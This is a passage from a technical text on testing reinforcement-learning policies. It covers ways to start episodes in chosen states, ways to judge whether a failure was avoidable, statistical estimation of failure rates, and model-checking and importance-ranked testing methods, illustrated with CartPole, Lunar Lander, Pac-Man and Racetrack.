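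The reply holds only if the tester tests every suspicion and the tests can settle it. Three HIGHLIGHTS users had the right idea but dropped it because their clips couldn't confirm it. Test time is also limited, so a misleading explanation may use up episodes that would have revealed a fault elsewhere. Olson and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the group that saw real frames: "No explanation is better than a bad explanation".

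Testing every suspected fault doesn't address faults that the explanation omits. If the tree with 98% fidelity shows the policy pushing correctly near the ends of the track when it actually pushes the wrong way, the tester suspects nothing and never runs the episodes that would expose the mistake. A second kind of explanation may not help if both rely on the same recorded episodes, since neither has data on states that the policy never visited.

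The tester can check whether the explanation misses faults by starting some episodes outside all the suspicious regions. If those episodes also fail, the explanation is incomplete, and the tester can use their starting states to find which part of the policy it left out.

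## Starting an episode in a chosen state

After using an explanation to find a suspicious region, the tester has to get the policy into it. In CartPole this takes one line of code, because the policy's four inputs are the whole physical state. Other tasks often have state variables that are not among the policy's inputs, so how the tester reaches the region affects what they can conclude from a failure.

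### Setting the simulator's variables

The quickest way is to overwrite the environment's state variables, but standard interfaces often have no function for this. Gymnasium's CartPole lets the user change the range of starting values, but the same range applies to all four variables, so the user can't set separate bounds for each.

Gross and colleagues built Gimitest partly to solve this problem. The tool wraps the two functions that these environments share, reset and step, and runs the tester's code before and after each one. Code that runs after a reset can overwrite the initial state. The tester can also change properties of the environment, such as gravity, and alter the observations that reach the policy. Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers haven't studied it with third-party simulators such as Carla, an autonomous driving simulator.

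They tried it on a Lunar Lander policy, keeping the landscape fixed and varying only the initial force on the spacecraft, from −1,000 to 1,000 on each of two axes. The policy landed safely from most starts but did especially badly when the force pushed the craft down and to the right. They didn't report whether any other policy could have landed from those starts.

With this method, a tester can easily forget to update the first observation after changing the state. The policy then chooses its first action using the observation that the reset function returned, which describes the old state.

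Hidden variables make it harder to start an episode in a chosen state. A Pac-Man screenshot shows where the ghosts are, but not which way they are heading or how long a frightened ghost will stay harmless. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to play the game and measured how much the headings matter to a program that checks the model's moves for danger. The program had the correct positions of the player and the pellets in 431 recorded states, but it rejected every action it tested in 292 of them. When the true ghost headings were added, it did so in only 92. A tester who puts every ghost on the right square but leaves the headings at their default values has therefore set up a different state from the intended one.

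Some combinations of values are physically impossible. If a tester sets a walking robot's joints and height independently, a foot may end up inside the floor, and the simulator may throw the robot into the air at the next step. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses random changes to game states that are designed to stay within valid bounds. Bounds on single variables can't exclude every impossible combination. CartPole doesn't have this problem, since any position and velocity of the cart can occur with any angle and angular velocity of the pole.

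### Replaying a recorded run

A tester can instead start from the initial state of a recorded run and repeat the run's actions up to the chosen moment. This gives the hidden variables their correct values without the tester having to know what they are.

Replay works only if the simulator produces the same result every time. The tester therefore has to record both the actions and the random seed, the number that fixes all the simulator's chance events. A new software version or a different order of calculations on a graphics card can still introduce tiny differences, which may grow over hundreds of steps. The tester can detect such divergence by comparing the final state with the recorded one.

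The random seed also has to change when the test begins. Otherwise the later chance events will match the recording too, and a deterministic policy will produce the same episode in every repeat.

Some simulators can save their complete state and restore it later, so the tester does not have to replay the episode. Replaying and restoring both reach only states that have already occurred. To vary these states, the tester can stop a few steps earlier or change the last few actions.

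### Letting another policy drive there

A second policy can steer the agent into the region and then hand control to the policy being tested, as in the clips of unusual states that Frost and colleagues showed people. This method doesn't require write access to the simulator, and in principle it works on a real machine. But the tester needs a second policy that can reach the region, and the state it reaches will rarely have exactly the intended values.

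*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) presents π-fuzz, a tool that combines driving with direct setting. The tool restores an initial state or an earlier test state, takes a random number of steps from there, and keeps the final state as a new test. In some walks it picks actions at random, and in others it samples them from the tested policy's action probabilities.

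Random actions can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable before the test begins. For tasks where this happens too often, Eniser and colleagues added walks to π-fuzz that choose actions according to the policy's probabilities. In Lunar Lander, π-fuzz found an average of 22.5 avoidable failures per run with purely random walks and 59.1 when some walks followed the policy's probabilities.

A policy with memory also needs a history that matches the chosen state. Many game-playing agents receive the last four frames instead of one, and others carry an internal memory from step to step. If the tester sets the variables directly, the policy may start with four copies of the same frame, in which nothing appears to move, and a failure could then come from the missing history. Replay fills the memory correctly if the policy processes every recorded observation. If something else controls the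 agent until the test starts, the tester can feed the observations to the policy and ignore its actions until then, but the policy's memory will reflect a path it might never have taken itself. Eniser and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only policies without memory.

### Drawing starts from a region

A tester has three ways to draw starting states from a region such as the invented CartPole box, where the cart is far to the right and the pole leans right.

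- Uniform sampling gives every part of the box the same weight. It needs no recordings and covers places where the policy seldom goes, including some it can never reach.
- Sampling around recorded states takes states that occurred in the box and adds a little noise to each. This keeps the combinations of values realistic.
- Sampling by entry uses the states in which ordinary episodes first enter the box. Each entry counts once, however long the policy then stays.

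Suppose again that the policy fails from 5% of starts in the inner half of the box, up to 1.85 units, and from 90% in the outer half. Suppose also that the pole usually starts to lean to the right only when the cart is far out, so 95% of entries happen in the outer half. The cart crosses that half quickly on its way off the track, so only 80% of the recorded states are there. If the failure rates within each half stay the same, the three methods give very different results.

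| Sampling method | Share of starts in the outer half | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 47.5% |
| Around recorded states | 80% | 73% |
| By entry | 95% | 86% |

Only sampling by entry shows how much the box contributes to failures in ordinary use. If one ordinary episode in 2,000 enters the box, about one in 2,300 enters it and then fails. Using the failure rate from uniform sampling would give an estimate of one in 4,200. But sampling by entry is slow, because collecting 100 entry states would take about 200,000 ordinary episodes. Uniform sampling is usually better for a first search, when the tester doesn't yet know where in the box the policy fails.

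Random starts can also land close together and test nearly the same situation repeatedly. π-fuzz can reject a new state if it is too close to one already kept. In Lunar Lander, this reduced the average number of avoidable failures found from 336.2 to 59.1, but those failures were more varied.

### How restarts made Pac-Man look easier

In *Where It Breaks*, the choice of starting states affected the success rates, although the restarts were for training. In this part of the study, the model read the maze as text and chose a direction at each step. In the last training stage, it had to eat 118 pellets while avoiding four ghosts. Wang and colleagues saved complete simulator states from 4 to 32 steps before a death and began most training episodes from them. The remaining pellets and lives carried over, and the original step limit still applied.

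Between training updates 271 and 320, the model cleared the maze in 4,081 of 6,240 restarts (65%) and in 986 of 1,560 ordinary starts (63%). The model often had far less of the game left to play after a restart, so the similar rates don't show that the states before a death are as easy as the start of the game. Wang and colleagues say that the two sets of starts aren't treatment and control groups.

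In one later batch from this stage of training, the model cleared all 192 games. Of the 132 restarts at the highest difficulty, 96 began with at most 15 pellets left, and 48 of those had only one. All 132 began from one of eleven states that the researchers had saved from three episodes on two maps. Restarted games lasted 117 steps on average, compared with 363 for games from ordinary starts in the same batch.

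Wang and colleagues ran validation only from ordinary starts, on mazes they had set aside. A checkpoint from about the same time cleared 54 of 96 validation games. Its weights differed from those that produced the perfect batch, so the gap between the results doesn't isolate the effect of the starting states. The study has no controlled comparison of ordinary starts with restarts.

A tester can avoid this problem by counting failures over a fixed number of steps after each start. In Pac-Man, for example, the tester could check whether a ghost catches the player within 50 steps, however many pellets are left.

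### Could the policy have reached the state?

When the policy fails from a chosen start state, the tester should ask whether the policy could have reached that state from an ordinary start. It could if the state comes from one of the policy's own ordinary episodes. A state that another policy reached is physically possible, but the tested policy might never reach it. If the tester sets the state's variables directly, the state might be physically impossible, or possible but never reached by the tested policy.

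The tester can look for a route to the state by running ordinary episodes and recording how close each one comes to it. In a task with continuous variables, an episode is unlikely to match the state exactly, so the tester looks for one that comes very close and then fails in the same way. The tester can speed this up with a search that adjusts the initial state to bring the episode closer to the chosen state.

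Failing to find a route is weaker evidence, because ordinary episodes can easily miss a region that the policy rarely enters. A state that the policy can't reach on its own still matters if a person might put the system there, for example by switching on a driving policy partway through a sharp bend.

### A pole that nothing could have saved

A tester also needs to know whether the failure was avoidable. No start within the bounds of the CartPole box fails at the very next step, but some eventually fail whatever the policy does. At one corner of the box, the pole leans 9° to the right and is falling further right at 60° per second. The best response is to push right at every step. With Gymnasium's default settings, where a step lasts 0.02 seconds, the pole then moves as follows.

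| Pushes to the right | Pole angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0° | 60° per second |
| 1 | 10.2° | 46° per second |
| 2 | 11.1° | 33° per second |
| 3 | 11.8° | 20° per second |
| 4 | 12.2° | 7° per second |

The pole crosses the 12° limit after the fourth push. A push to the left would only make it fall faster, so all 16 sequences of four pushes end in failure. A tester who counts this episode as a fault blames the policy for a failure that the starting state caused. If 20 starts lie close enough to this corner, the policy fails from all 20, and retraining can't prevent any of the failures.

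If the pole had been falling at 50° per second, the same pushes would have stopped it at about 11.4°. A policy that dropped it within those four steps would have made a mistake.

Testers can try every sequence when a failure happens this quickly, but not when a cart runs off the track after 40 steps, so they need other ways to decide whether a failure was avoidable.

### Searching for a safe alternative

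Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, search for another policy that would have stayed safe. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid every violation from there, regardless of chance. They call a safe state a bug if the tested policy can still fail from it.

One mistake can produce many bugs. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the earlier states of that drive are bugs too, including the one 27 steps before, when it turned a corner. Jain and colleagues therefore define a fault more narrowly, as a decision made in a safe state that can lead to a state from which no policy is certain to stay safe. In CartPole, this would be the push after which no later pushes could prevent failure. Some search-based testing methods look for the boundary states where such decisions happen.

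Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the policy from an ordinary initial state and steer the chance events towards a violation.
2. Go back through the failed run from its end, searching at each state for other decisions that would have stayed safe.
3. Mark every decision that took the run out of the safe states.

The policy makes all its own decisions in the first step, so every state on the run is reachable, although the run may be very unlikely. The tasks included stacking blocks, driving a truck and a version of CartPole. The best search method found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and nearly always exactly one. When Jain and colleagues tested single states, the search usually took less than a second.

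They also checked whether changing at most one decision per run would make the policy safe. For a considerable share of the bugs this wasn't enough, so avoiding a failure may require correcting more than one action, even when the failure is avoidable.

The search needs a formal model that lists every possible outcome of every action, which many simulators don't have. The search also ignores how likely each outcome is. If a gust that topples a walking robot is possible at every step, no state is safe in this sense, so the search would find no faults however badly the robot walks.

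### Comparing with an easier state

The method of Eniser and colleagues requires only a simulator. It compares two states, one plainly easier than the other, such as a stretch of highway and the same stretch with one car removed. If the policy gets through the harder state but crashes in the easier one, the crash was avoidable, because the driving that worked in the harder state would also have worked in the easier one.

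When chance plays a part, they compare probabilities. Let P(s) be the probability that the tested policy fails from state s, and P*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there. Suppose that t is easier than s, but the tested policy fails more often from t. Then

P(t) > P(s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

The tester observed the first inequality, the second holds for any policy, and the third is the definition of "easier." Together they imply that some policy would fail less often from t.

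In a highway game small enough to check exactly, this method found an average of 553.2 of the 588.7 states (94%) in which the policy failed more often than necessary. In Lunar Lander, a separate search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash would have at least doubled the number blamed on the policy.

Estimating each probability took 50 runs, so Eniser and colleagues also tried a faster version that fixes the seed and compares single runs. This version can wrongly attribute a failure to the policy, because a different action may succeed only because of the chance events that the seed produces. It was a good substitute in Lunar Lander, where 98% of the failures it identified as avoidable also passed the comparison over 50 runs.

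The method can confirm that a failure was avoidable, but it can't prove that one was unavoidable, because it may miss a harder state in which the policy does better. The harder state also has to be similar to the one where the policy failed, because the policy is unlikely to succeed in a much harder one.

Someone has to decide which states are easier, and they can get it wrong. Gross and colleagues used the method on CartPole, treating a state as easier if the pole is closer to vertical, and found over 100 bugs. That assumption fails when the cart is moving right near the right end, because the pole must lean left before the cart can turn back. Setting the pole upright would make this state harder, and a tester could mistake an unavoidable failure for a fault. For planning tasks, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) finds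 suitable pairs of states automatically by checking whether one state can match every move available in the other.

### Trying other policies

A tester who has several trained policies can run them all from the same starting state. Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, combines a starting state with a fixed seed and accepts the pair as solvable if at least one policy from a chosen set passes.

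Using 15 policies, they confirmed that about 40% to 90% of the generated cases were solvable, depending on the game and on how they generated the cases. They suspect that many of the others are unsolvable but haven't proved it. All 15 policies came from the same training script, so they may share a weakness that makes a solvable case look unsolvable.

A pass can also be misleading, because a policy passed if it survived the first ten steps. Ten steps are enough to show the pole falling when an episode starts in the corner of the CartPole box. But a cart that is certain to run off the track can easily last that long, so the tester would have to run each policy for much longer before calling such a start solvable.

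After sorting the failures, the tester should remove the hopeless starts from both the failures and the total. Suppose 143 of 300 starts in the box end in failure, and 90 of them were hopeless. That leaves 53 failures from the 210 starts where the policy could have stayed safe, a rate of about 25% instead of 48%. The tester should count unclassified failures separately, because treating them all as avoidable or all as hopeless could change the rate considerably.

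## Repeated episodes and the failure rate of a region

After removing the hopeless starts, the tester divides the number of failures by the number of remaining episodes. The result is only an estimate of the region's conditional failure rate, and a second set of episodes would give a somewhat different one.

For example, a driving policy might, according to an explanation, brake too late before sharp bends. The suspicious region contains the states in which the car approaches a bend on a wet road at 12 to 20 metres per second, and the policy fails if the car leaves the road. One episode is too few to estimate the failure rate well. The 95% confidence interval is 2.5% to 100% if the car leaves the road, and 0% to 97.5% if it stays on.

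### Three sources of variation

Two episodes from this region can end differently for three reasons. They may start at different speeds or positions. The environment may vary by chance, here through patches of road with more or less grip. The policy may also be random, since some policies sample each action according to its probability instead of always taking the most probable one. The tester should run the policy in the mode that people will use, because the two modes can have different failure rates.

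Repeating one start varies only the chance events and the policy's own choices, so it adds nothing if neither is random.

### New starts or more repeats

A tester who can afford 200 episodes might run one from each of 200 starts, or ten from each of 20. With k independently drawn starts and m repeats of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var = [p(1 − p) / k] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

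where p is the region's true failure rate and ρ is the correlation between two episodes from the same start. The second factor is the general formula for an average of m correlated values. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, prove it for training examples, to show why many different critical examples can be worth more than one repeated many times.

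The correlation depends on how much the failure probability F(s) differs between starts:

ρ = Var(F(s)) / [p(1 − p)]

Two regions with the same failure rate can therefore need different designs. In an even region, the policy has a 9% chance of failing from each start. In a patchy region, it has a 90% chance of failing from each of a tenth of the starts and never fails from the rest, so its average failure rate is also 9%. The correlation between episodes from the same start is 0 in the even region and about 0.89 in the patchy one.

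| Design, 200 episodes in total | Worth in independent starts, even region | Worth in independent starts, patchy region |
|---|---|---|
| 200 starts, 1 episode each | 200 | 200 |
| 50 starts, 4 episodes each | 200 | about 54 |
| 20 starts, 10 episodes each | 200 | about 22 |

New starts are never worse than repeats for estimating the failure rate, and the tester doesn't know in advance whether the region is patchy or even. Repeats are useful afterwards for telling which it is. Ten more episodes from a start that failed would produce about nine failures in the patchy region and about one in the even region. Repeats also make sense when new starts are hard to get, for example because the tester has to wait for an ordinary episode to enter the region.

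### From a count to an interval

Suppose the policy fails in 18 of 200 episodes, each from a new start. The estimated failure rate is p̂ = 18/200 = 9%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of independent starts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 failures in 200 starts, the interval runs from about 5.8% to 13.8%. If the tester treated 20 starts with ten repeats each as 200 independent starts, the interval would be far too narrow in a region where the failure rate varies a lot from one start to another.

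A 95% interval should contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, examine which methods meet this requirement in statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a system has some property by simulating the system many times. They class the Wilson interval as unsound because it reaches the stated confidence only on average over all possible true rates. For some rates, a 95% Wilson interval misses the true value more than 5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact binomial probabilities, meets the requirement for every rate.

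| Method | 95% interval for 18 failures in 200 |
|---|---|
| Textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) | 5.0% to 13.0% |
| Wilson | 5.8% to 13.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 5.4% to 13.9% |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 18.6% |

The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson hardly matters in this example. For a safety claim that other people will rely on, Clopper-Pearson's guarantee justifies its slightly wider interval. The textbook formula is a poor choice for rare failures. If no episode fails, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the region has been proved safe.

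### When no episode fails

If the failure rate is p, the chance that all n episodes pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 200 episodes without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

We also can't rank policies that all have a count of zero. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent, saved at different points in training, to find the most reliable one. 36 of them never fell during random testing, so the test gave no reason to prefer one of those 36 over another.

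### How many episodes to run

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of episodes that is sufficient whatever the true rate is. To estimate the rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738 episodes. The formula is simple but gives more episodes than necessary. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a proof that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. Budde and colleagues report that Clopper-Pearson needs the most episodes when half of them fail. Even then, about 400 are enough for a margin of five percentage points.

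A margin of five percentage points may still be too wide when failures are rare. If the policy fails in 1% of episodes, an estimate of 0% to 6% isn't precise enough to show whether the region needs attention. At low failure rates, the size of the error relative to the rate depends more on the number of observed failures than on the number of episodes. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so it is about 32% with ten failures and 10% with 100.

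The tester should fix the number of episodes in advance. Budde and colleagues warn that checking the interval after every episode and stopping once it looks narrow enough breaks the guarantee, even with Clopper-Pearson intervals. The width of the interval depends on the observed rate, so the tester tends to stop when that rate happens to be extreme. One remedy is to work in two stages, using a first batch to estimate the rate roughly and then calculating how many more episodes to run. Each stage gets part of the allowed error probability. Another remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once, so the tester can check the interval at any time.

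### What the region adds to ordinary failures

A conditional failure rate of 9% sounds alarming, but its importance depends on how often the policy gets into the region. Suppose 50 of 10,000 ordinary episodes enter it, which is 0.5%. If 9% of those then fail, the region accounts for

0.005 × 0.09 = 0.00045

of all ordinary episodes, or about one failure in 2,200. If the policy's overall failure rate is one in 1,000, this region is responsible for nearly half of its failures, and the tester still has to look for the rest elsewhere.

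Both factors are estimates. The 95% interval for the share of episodes that enter the region runs from about 0.38% to 0.66%. Multiplying the lower ends of the two factors' intervals gives one failure in 4,600 episodes, and multiplying the upper ends gives one in 1,100. Both intervals contain their true values at the same time in at least about 90% of cases.

Starting episodes in the region also greatly reduces the testing needed. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these failures, a tester needs about 6,700 ordinary episodes but only about 32 that start in the region. The reduction is just as large when nothing fails. After 200 episodes in the region without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1.5%, which means the region causes at most about one failure in 13,000 ordinary episodes. Ordinary testing would need about 40,000 episodes without a failure to support the same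 claim.

### Correcting for starts the policy seldom sees

Sampling starting states uniformly can give a wrong estimate of this risk, as it can in the CartPole box. The tester of the driving policy drew speeds uniformly between 12 and 20 metres per second, but the policy may usually enter the region at close to 12 metres per second, where it is safe.

Suppose 100 of the test starts were below 16 metres per second and two of them failed, while 16 of the 100 faster starts failed. Of the 50 ordinary episodes that entered the region, 45 entered in the slower half. The tester can correct for the difference by giving each start xᵢ a weight:

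wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

estimated rate = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

Here p is the probability of the start among ordinary entries, q is its probability in the test, and cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this weighting importance sampling. A slower start gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a faster one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted rate is (2 × 1.8 + 16 × 0.2)/200 = 3.4%, so the region causes about one failure in 5,900 ordinary episodes, rather than the one in 2,200 that the unweighted rate gives.

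The tester must give every start that could lead to an ordinary failure some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for starts that are never tested. Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is about 122 for the 200 driving episodes. Two crashes contribute more than half of the weighted total, so it makes sense to run more episodes in the slower half next.

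He and colleagues lost much more precision in a test on a real robot arm, which had to put a banana on a plate. They ran 50 trials from starts that a learned model rated as risky, but after weighting, these gave only about as much information as 12 unweighted trials. They estimated the original policy's failure rate at 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to weighted outcomes, so they used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 50 trials at random from the recorded ones, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. They caution that the interval leaves out any uncertainty in the risk model.

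Weighted starts can also reduce the number of episodes needed to estimate the overall failure rate. Uesato and colleagues showed that, when chance also affects the outcome, the best method is to sample each start in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its failure probability. If two starts are equally common, one with a failure probability of 64% is eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 1%. They didn't know the true failure probabilities, so they used their network's predictions. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 from ordinary starts. In a driving task, they needed 750 instead of 11,000.

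If the predictor misses a dangerous group of starts, the estimate will often be too low. The few failures that would correct it carry very large weights, and a short test will probably not include any of them. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary tests and using their result if they produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

The same correction works for chance events during an episode. In the drone task, six gusts to the left in a row happened about once in a million attempts. A tester who raises the probability of each gust from 0.1 to 0.5 sees such a run about once in 64 attempts and gives it a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064, which brings the estimate back to one in a million. Xu, Huang and colleagues (*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, 2021) and Corso, Kim and colleagues (*A Deep Reinforcement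 Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, 2022) train models to choose these altered probabilities. In a long episode, the weight is the product of many such ratios. It can vary enormously between episodes, so a few of them may dominate the estimate.

### A control group

The tester also needs to compare the 9% with failure rates from other starting states. Episodes from ordinary starts show whether the region is more dangerous than normal driving. They don't show whether the explanation was useful, because almost any unusual state is harder than an ordinary start. To test the explanation, the tester needs a second control group, such as random reachable states in which the car is moving at about the same speed.

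If six of 200 control episodes fail, the control rate is 3%, about six percentage points below the region's rate, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 11 points. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in 1% to 2% of such comparisons. If 12 control episodes had failed, the difference would be three points, and chance would produce one that large about a quarter of the time. The region's failure rate would still be about 9%, but the tester would have little reason to credit the explanation with finding it.

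### Many regions and fresh episodes

An explanation often suggests many regions, and testing them all makes a false alarm likely. If a tester compares 20 harmless regions with controls, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error among the regions. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe this as standard practice in a form of statistical model checking that estimates thousands of transition probabilities at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, even if the estimates depend on each other. For 20 regions and a total error of 5%, each region gets 0.25%.

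The interval for 18 failures in 200 then widens to about 4.5% to 17%, and the comparison with six control failures is no longer convincing. The extra testing is manageable because the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Hoeffding's formula gives 1,337 episodes per region instead of 738. The tester could also use a small first batch to drop most regions and correct only for those that remain, provided the final test uses new episodes.

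New episodes are needed to estimate a region's failure rate whenever the old ones helped to choose the region. Suppose a tree divides the state space into 100 regions, the policy fails from 5% of starts in every region, and each region has 20 recorded episodes. There is an 80% chance that at least one region shows four or more failures, a rate of 20% or higher. The tester would pick that region, but its high failure rate would be mostly due to chance. In new episodes, the rate would fall to about 5%.

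The fresh episodes must also begin from new states, since a deterministic system started from the same states would only reproduce the old failures. He and colleagues ran their final tests on scenes they had not used to train the risk model or choose its settings.

### Deep statistical model checking

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, measure a policy's failure rate from many starting states. A neural network policy chooses every action, a formal model of the task samples the random events, and a statistical model checker runs the episodes and estimates the probability of a crash.

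They tried it on Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the policy can change the car's speed by at most one unit in each direction. The road is slippery, so each change has a 20% chance of failing and leaving the speed as it was. They started the car at a standstill in every cell of the map and estimated the crash probability from each cell to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's formula would require 18,445 episodes per cell for this.

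The resulting heat maps showed large differences within and between tracks. Crash probabilities were mostly below 10% on the smallest of three tracks, but above 50% over considerable areas of the other two. The risk generally rose with distance from the goal, but the smallest track also had a dangerous left turn shortly before the finish.

Two comparisons revealed faults that didn't show in the training scores. On one track, continuing training from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes slightly raised the average return, and the policy reached the goal more often overall, but in an area near the start its chance of reaching the goal fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a policy trained only from the starting line had found a route along the bottom and never learned to drive the top part. Another policy, trained from random points on the track, didn't have this gap.

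Gros and colleagues also made the road more slippery than in training, so that half of all speed changes failed and some crashes were unavoidable. Because they had a formal model, they could calculate the best possible chance of reaching the goal from each cell and compare the policy's chance with it. The policy matched the best possible chance only near the goal line, so much of its poor performance elsewhere was avoidable.

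They later drew the same track on finer grids, with up to almost 150 million states. The number of episodes needed per starting cell hardly increased. It depended more on how mixed the outcomes were. Weak policies that nearly always crashed and strong ones that nearly always finished needed fewer episodes than those in between.

This work covers steps 3 and 4 of the procedure, using map cells as regions and no explanation to choose them. Testing every cell is practical when a map has a few hundred of them, but not when a state has dozens of variables. In that case, an explanation could help to decide which regions to test. The heat maps don't show how often crashes happen in ordinary driving. A car that enters a bend at full speed is in a different state from one that starts there at a standstill, and may be much more likely to crash. To make the maps reflect ordinary driving, a tester would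 have to record the speeds at which the policy passes through each cell and start episodes at those speeds.

According to the project's website, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, developers can use such results to retrain a policy where it is weak, and a later version runs the tests at regular intervals during training.

Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied statistical model checking to learned controllers for a car on a hill, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, trained networks to imitate a slow planning algorithm in Frozen Lake and Pac-Man. They point out that a network can choose correctly almost all the time and still go wrong at crucial moments, so they also used statistical model checking to judge the networks by the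 results of simulated games.

Mazouni and colleagues note that the method of Gros and colleagues needs a formal model of the task that a computer can run. With only an ordinary simulator, a tester can still start episodes in every cell and count the crashes, but can't calculate the best possible result. The tester therefore needs another way to tell which crashes were avoidable.

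## Explanation-guided tests compared with other ways of finding failures

An explanation should do more than help a tester find more failures than random starts would, because a tester with a simulator can also use one of several programs that search for failures without explaining the policy. An explanation is worth the effort if, for the same amount of testing, it leads to more failures than these programs find or to failures they miss.

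### Importance-driven testing

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) ranks states by how much the decision there affects safety, then checks the policy's decisions in that order. Like the risk trees of Rieder and colleagues, the method needs a model that gives the probability of every transition. It also needs a policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

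For every state, the method calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the probability of staying safe. The optimistic estimate assumes that every decision not yet checked is the best possible one, and the pessimistic estimate assumes that each is the worst. The policy's true probability of staying safe lies between the two.

The rank of a state is

rank(s) = max e(s,a) − min e(s,a), taken over all actions a

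where e(s,a) is the optimistic estimate after action a. The formula has the same form as the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS, but the numbers come from the model instead of the agent's Q-values. Errors in those Q-values therefore can't push a dangerous state down the list.

The method repeats four steps:

1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Class a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate reaches the required probability, and as a failure if even its optimistic estimate falls short.
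3. Rank the states and look up the policy's action in the highest-ranked ones.
4. Delete the actions that the policy didn't choose in those states from the model.

It stops when the two estimates nearly agree everywhere.

Suppose a road has three cells and ends at a cliff. In each cell, the agent can drive on or turn off to safety. The table shows the pessimistic and optimistic estimates for each cell.

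| Stage | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3, next to the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any look-up | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| The policy drives on in cell 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| The policy turns off in cell 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At first, only cell 3 ranks high, because an agent that drives on from cell 1 or 2 can still turn off later. The look-up then shows that the policy drives over the cliff from cell 3. Driving on from cell 2 is therefore fatal too, so cell 2 moves to the top of the ranking. The policy turns off there, which makes cell 1 safe as well, so nobody has to look up the policy's decision in cell 1.

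The unsafe region grows backwards from a hazard because each bad decision raises the rank of the states that lead to it. It stops growing where the policy still chooses well, so the tester gets a whole region with its boundary instead of one failing state. States where no policy could be safe enough count as failures before the first look-up, which lets the tester separate them from the policy's mistakes.

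### What the ranking saved

To measure the value of the ranking, Pranger and colleagues also ran the method with states picked at random, using the same model and estimates. Their smallest task was a 7×7 grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles, which had 196 states because the agent could face four ways in each cell. For a policy that had always started training from the same state, the method with the ranking looked up the policy's action 33 times to class 145 states as safe and 51 as failures, while random selection required looking it up in almost every state. A second policy, trained from random starting states, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

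In a drone task with 25,517 states, the policy had to avoid buildings and stay within the boundaries with a probability of at least 95%. A method designed to make policies safe produced one for each of five levels of wind noise. At the three lowest levels, the policies met the 95% requirement in every state where that was possible. At the two highest levels, they missed it in 15 and 775 states where another policy would have met it.

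Random testing of the same policies, with 50,000 queries to the policy and at most three steps per test, produced an average of 613 failed tests at the noise level with only 15 avoidable failure states. Most of these tests probably started in hopeless states, or in states that met the 95% requirement, where they failed only by chance. A raw count of failed tests would have made the policy look much worse than it was.

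The ranking cut the total time from 1,793 to 269 seconds at the lowest noise level and from 4,016 to 2,422 seconds at the highest. Most of the saving came from the program recalculating its estimates fewer times. Very little came from the look-ups, which took about 0.02 seconds at the lowest noise level. In another test, where agents had to find their way through part of Barcelona, the ranking saved about a third of the time for one policy but none for another.

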